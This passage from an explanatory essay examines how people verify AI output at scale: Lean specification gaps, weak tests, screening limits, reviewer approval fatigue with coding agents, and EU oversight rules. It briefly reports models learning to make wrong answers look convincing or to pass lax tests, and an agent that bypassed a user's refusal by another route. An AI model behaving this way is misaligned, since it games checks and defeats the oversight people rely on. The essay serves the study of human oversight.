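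OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts a day after publication because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so formalizing the argument would have exposed an error of this kind.

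The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that count covers only problems found in the first few days. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean.

Experts have struggled to read some of the manuscripts at all. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unchecked in late November. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, reports that a number theorist whose own work the proof had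 simplified said he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### Proving the wrong statement

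Even the 300 formalised results need some human checking. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The difference between what people want to establish and what the formal statement requires is called the specification gap.

Fermat's Last Theorem provides a small example. It says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

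aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose somebody translates it into Lean and forgets the word "positive". Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept a proof that the statement is false. Every step of that proof is correct, and Fermat's theorem is still true.

A careless assumption can have the opposite effect and make a statement too easy to prove. "Every even prime number greater than 2 ends in 7" is true, because there are no such numbers. An assumption that nothing can satisfy may be much harder to spot in a long formal statement.

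The written paper and the formal proof can also contain different arguments. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument people read in the paper. The short and long answers in Obaid ul Islam's study had the same problem.

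The gap between formal statements and the intended problems matters less when reviewers read the statements well. Suppose 5% of formal statements don't match the intended problem, and a reviewer catches 80% of these and never rejects a good one. Then about 1% of the results the reviewer accepts prove something other than what was intended. That figure doesn't depend on the length of the proofs, so the reviewer can spend all their time on the statements.

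### Tests that accept wrong programs or reject right ones

Software tests are a weaker kind of specification because they check a program only on particular inputs, and they have the same gap. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, but tests only whether the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes. If the output must also be as long as the input, a program that returns 1, 2, 3 and so on still passes. The requirement is complete only when the output must also contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

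Tests can also be too strict. A program might meet every requirement in the task description but fail because a test checks for a particular error message that the description didn't specify.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic tests. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

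Tests that are too lax do more harm when developers use them for training, as in Wen's experiments, where models learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests. So somebody has to review the tests, which may be nearly as much work as reviewing the program. This review is worth the effort when the same tests apply to many programs or to every later version of one.

### Advice, policy analysis and research plans

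Nobody can write a complete specification for most open-ended work. Good advice depends on what the person wants, which they may not have said or even decided. People disagree about which effects of a policy count and how much. Whether a research plan is a good one depends partly on what the experiments will find. But all three contain parts that a program can check:

| | A program can check | A person has to judge |
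|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Whether a dose is within the permitted range; whether a database lists an interaction between two drugs | Whether the treatment suits the patient's life and wishes |
| Policy analysis | Whether the totals add up; whether quotations match the law | Which effects matter; whether the assumptions fit the case |
| Research plan | Whether the cited papers exist; whether the sample is large enough for the stated effect | Whether the question is worth asking; whether the experiment would answer it |

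It often helps to separate the assumptions from the calculation. Suppose an AI recommends cutting a city's bus fares by 10% and predicts that revenue will fall by 6.4%. The prediction assumes that each 1% cut in fares brings 0.4% more journeys, so journeys rise by 4%:

0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936

A program can confirm this, so the reviewer only has to decide whether 0.4 is realistic for this city. If the true figure is 0.8, revenue falls by just 2.8%. A long report might hide the 0.4 in a footnote, but in a format with a field for each assumption, the reviewer would see it. Similarly, with a Lean proof, the person reads the assumptions and leaves the steps to the machine. But in policy analysis the assumptions are usually the most doubtful part, and a model may rely on some that it never lists.

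In the police assessment, a program could check dates against the case file, confirm that quotations appear in the interviews and count previous convictions. If the case file lists the witnesses, the program could also flag every name the assessment leaves out, including the missing witness. Some omissions will be harmless, such as a neighbour who saw nothing, so an officer would still have to read what the missing witness said and decide whether it changes the assessment.

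## What happens when there is more output than reviewers can read?

An officer who takes 42 minutes to read a 20-page police assessment can read ten in a seven-hour day. If the model writes 1,000 a day, the force needs 100 officers to read them all, or a way to choose which ones to leave unread.

A common solution is to screen every output with little effort and check a few carefully. The screen might be a program, a second model, or a person who skims the first page. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) calculates how much a screen can help.

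### Cheap screening and scarce checks

You's model uses five quantities:

| | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Items screened | 10,000 |
| B | Items that reviewers can check carefully | 100 |
| p | Share of items that are informative, meaning that a careful check would tell reviewers something they want to know | 1% |
| J | Mutual information between an item's screening score and whether the item is informative | 0.001 bits |
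| I_ver | Information gained by checking an informative item | 1 bit |

Checking an uninformative item provides nothing. The information that reviewers gain in total is at most

B × I_ver × (p + √(ln 2 / 2) × √(JK/B))

The expression in brackets limits the share of checked items that are informative. Choosing items at random gives a share of p, and the square-root term is the most that screening can add. In the example, the limit is

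0.01 + 0.59 × √(0.001 × 10,000 / 100) = 0.01 + 0.186 = 0.196

Under the bound, up to about 20 of the 100 checked items could therefore be informative, compared with 1 if reviewers chose at random. Even a very weak screen might help a lot, because reviewers can use it to pick the top 1% of a large pool.

The same limit on the share applies if "informative" means "contains a serious error". The pool then has 100 faulty items, so even if reviewers checked 20 items and found a serious error in each, 80 faulty items would remain unchecked.

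### Why real screens do worse

With a screen that provides 0.001 bits of information per item, reviewers can expect at most six or seven informative items in 100 checks, not 20. If their choice of items raised the informative share from 1% to 20%, that choice would carry 0.0065 bits per item about which items are informative. By the data-processing inequality, the choice can't carry more information than the scores it is based on.

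The screen can reach even that number only by concentrating its information on the items that reviewers will check. It would flag exactly 100 items, six or seven of them informative, and would not distinguish among the other 9,900. If the scores instead follow a bell curve, the screen uses most of its information to rank thousands of items that nobody will check, and You's approximation for weak screens gives about two informative items in 100 checks.

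A bell curve has light tails, so very extreme scores almost never occur. Screening a million items instead of 10,000 would increase the improvement over random choice by only about half. With some heavy-tailed distributions, where a few items score far above the rest, the improvement would roughly triple.

For example, a program that looks up every cited reference might find no problems in most reports but three non-existent references in each of a few. Those few are almost certainly faulty. Scores for general writing quality are more likely to follow a bell curve, and the worst-written reports may be only slightly more likely to contain errors than the rest.

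The model also assumes that careful checks are always right and that nobody is trying to defeat the screen. Wen's experiments suggest that the second assumption can fail without anyone intending it, because language models rewarded for human approval learned to make wrong answers more convincing. If faulty reports come to look just like sound ones, J falls to zero and screening is no better than picking reports at random. If they look better than sound ones, picking the worst-looking reports is worse than random.

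### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have more output than their reviewers can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

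The company reached its target in the tenth month. By April 2026, it had labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI, and review had changed considerably:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

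The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 changes before, there were now 310. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number that received a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. So people were doing more reviewing, but the number of unreviewed changes grew ninefold. The changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61.

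He and colleagues estimated how much AI increased output by comparing how developers' output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. The review figures are only company-wide trends, so other changes at the company could have contributed to them. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, which makes it an extreme case.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most changes co-written by people and AI without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it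 studied received more comments on average than changes written by people.

He and colleagues also found that changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other changes, after adjusting for size. Reviewers who do look at AI-written code may therefore read it fairly closely. The shortage of review mainly affects the growing number of changes that reviewers approve without comment or never see.

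### Flat merge and revert rates

He and colleagues report that the share of changes the company accepted, or merged, fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted, or undid, an earlier change also fell slightly.

The merge rate is almost no evidence of how closely people read. The reviewer from the first section accepts 80% of outputs and provides 0.153 bits per verdict, but a colleague who accepts 80% at random without opening them provides no information.

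The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after review. If reviewers had started letting through many serious bugs that appeared quickly, developers would probably have reverted more changes. He and colleagues also found that within two weeks of an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

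But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to the change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert figures therefore leave out security holes that nobody has exploited and code that will be hard to modify next year. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

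We would also expect flat revert rates if the AI reviewers caught the same bugs as people, or if the human reviews that disappeared had never caught many bugs.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Many ask the user for permission along the way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

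According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show they are careless, since most requests are probably safe. Users are more critical of Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them.

The same announcement describes a direct test of attention. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

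Anthropic published these figures to support an automatic check that replaces most of the requests, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people with something to lose.

To convert the result to bits, suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones and 3% of the safe ones. Each verdict then provides 0.0015 of the 0.081 bits needed to know whether a command is dangerous. Only 4% of refusals are of dangerous commands.

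Some requests give even an attentive user little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the file does.

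In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of incidents or risky practices were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%), perhaps because they used agents more.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell.

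Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. The study didn't measure code quality, so the falling number of comments isn't enough to show that reviewers were less attentive.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

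Part of the explanation may be economic. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the "human-AI contracting paradox," in which an employer has to pay people more to keep checking an AI's work as the AI makes fewer errors.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a careful check costs a reviewer €1 of effort and catches any fault. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, only whether a fault later caused a failure, so it pays a bonus for every item that doesn't fail. A reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus only if the item was faulty. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if

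share of faulty items × bonus ≥ €1

If 10% of items are faulty, the bonus has to be at least €10. At 1%, it has to be €100, although a reviewer who never checks anything would still collect it 99% of the time.

Paying only for caught faults would cost less. If 1% of items have faults, a reward of €100 per fault averages €1 per item. But the reviewer would earn nothing from 99 items out of 100, and would have a reason to report faults that don't exist.

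According to Wharton, an employer facing these costs may rationally delay adopting the better AI, let it work unsupervised, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. An AI that fails only at certain recognisable tasks is easier to oversee than one that makes the same number of errors unpredictably, because people know which tasks to check.

Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, which pay can't explain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers psychological explanations. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task. An agent's user also has to do their own work while judging each step the agent takes.

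In a position paper that draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight also erodes reviewers' skills over time. A person who only approves code gets less practice at writing and debugging it, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". As experimental evidence, Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learning a new programming library understood code less well and were worse at debugging if they had used AI.

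### Choosing what to check

Reviewers who can't read everything can start where errors are most likely or most harmful. Suppose a team can check 100 of 1,000 changes. A hundred affect payments, and 5% of those are faulty, compared with 1% of the other 900. A random sample of 100 would include 1.4 faulty changes on average, while the 100 payment changes include five.

However, the other 900 changes contain nine faults, and the team would never find out if that number rose. If the team used 20 of its checks on a random sample of those changes, it would miss one more payment fault on average. The sample would also give only a weak warning, because at a fault rate of 1% it would include a faulty change just 18% of the time.

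Automatic checks can leave reviewers more time for what only people can judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends checking for each kind of error with the simplest mechanism that can detect it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking a sample of what people understand, rather than a sample of the code. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and questions the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. If a team understands only 80% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of finding something it doesn't understand. The audits would be much less likely to find a single bad change.

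### Planting errors

Managers can also plant errors to test whether reviewers are attentive, as Anthropic's researchers did. Suppose 1,000 reports contain five real faults, and the manager adds 45 faulty reports. About one report in 21 is then faulty, instead of one in 200. In the bonus example, the payment needed to make checking worthwhile falls from €200 to €21.

The planted faults also provide a catch rate. If reviewers find 27 of the 45, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%. This estimate applies to the real faults only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

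Planting errors takes up reviewers' time, and someone has to remove every planted error before anybody acts on it. It might also make reviewers better at spotting planted errors but not real ones. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure attention but did not test whether regular planting would restore it.

### Asking less often

If reviewers give less attention to the fiftieth request than to the first, having agents make fewer requests could help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), several coding agents can work in a sandbox, a closed-off area where their actions can't affect anything outside. They act freely there and ask for permission only when they need to do something outside it.

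Users could also approve a plan instead of every command. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do think about plans, perhaps because a plan shows what the agent is trying to do. But the agent may not follow the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Anthropic's automatic check goes further by having a model judge each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The announcement doesn't include how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the experiment, so we can't calculate how much information its verdicts carried. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

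Refusing a request may not stop the agent. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. According to the study, repeated approvals may also reflect habit or deadlines rather than growing trust. A tool that treats past approvals as permission for future requests could therefore base a standing rule on approvals that a user gave only because they were tired.

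### Limiting what comes in

Institutions that accept work from anyone have less control over how much arrives. In December 2025, Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito (2026) gives this example in *Flow-by-Flow* and argues that such institutions have to limit submissions.

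Reviewers can keep up only while

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage each year, g, while capacity grows by a fixed amount, equal to a fraction a of its starting level. If capacity starts at s times the load, reviewers fall behind after t years, where

(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

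If review capacity starts 50% above the load and grows each year by a tenth of its starting level, while the load grows by 30% a year, reviewers fall behind after a little over two years. Doubling the starting capacity delays this to six years. Halving the load's growth to 15% instead delays it to six and a half years, without any extra reviewers.

Some institutions have already limited how much people can submit. Naito reports that in 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, restricted each person to two submissions a month.

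A limit on the number of submissions can encourage people to make each one longer. Naito therefore proposes scoring submissions by features that a program can count, such as pages and claims, and capping the total score. Work above the cap would have to wait. In his simulations, this delayed when reviewers fell behind by a median of three years, but he assumed the parameters rather than measuring them. The advantage usually disappeared if the cap's effect on the review load faded within about six years.

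The cap applies regardless of content, so it delays important discoveries as much as worthless ones. A company can set limits more easily than a patent office because it controls its agents and can stop them from proposing new changes until people have reviewed the earlier ones.

### Is checking what limits the economy?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy. It claims that once AI can do most work cheaply, growth will depend on how much of that work people can verify.

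Suppose a firm spends eight hours writing each report and two hours checking it. If AI cuts the writing time to zero, the same staff can produce five times as many reports. After that, better AI won't increase the number of checked reports unless checking gets faster.

The firm could skip the checks. Suppose a report earns €100 and costs €1 to produce with AI and €50 to check. The firm makes €49 on a checked report and €99 on an unchecked one. If 5% of unchecked reports each cause €2,000 of harm to other people, the average harm is €100 per unchecked report, so each one makes society €1 worse off on average. The firm still earns more by skipping the checks unless the law makes it pay for the harm. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality.

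They also expect there to be fewer capable reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior tasks. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI* that they cite research showing that employment of younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%.

One objection is that checking can also take less work, through tests and formal proofs or by having one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues reply that two AIs may have the same blind spots and so approve each other's mistakes. That risk is real, but people can share an AI's blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed, so adding their verdicts would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

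Much work also doesn't need a separate check. Users quickly notice if a menu translation is useless, and a wrong change to a draft is easy to undo. For riskier work, a firm could rely on the AI's record and insure against failures, which Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend. But good records take time to build when failures are rare. An insurer would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 fail.

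Another objection is that unchecked AI work is acceptable if the AI makes fewer errors than people. Naito answers that in high-risk fields the number of serious failures matters more than the rate. If the error rate halves but the volume triples, there are 50% more failures. That answer leaves out the benefits of the extra work, which could outweigh the failures in some fields.

He's data don't settle the question. The company doubled its output per developer while people reviewed a smaller share of it, so human review didn't limit how much the company could produce. This fits the theory of Catalini and colleagues, who predict that firms will release unverified work and that the costs will stay hidden at first. We would need years of data on failures and maintenance costs to tell whether the additional output was worth as much as it appeared.

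### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the outputs, guard against relying on them too much, and override or reverse them.

An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

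Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how well overseers must understand a system. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate or minimum time per decision. An officer who had to approve 60 of the 20-page assessments in a day would need 42 hours to read them, however well the developer had designed the system for oversight.
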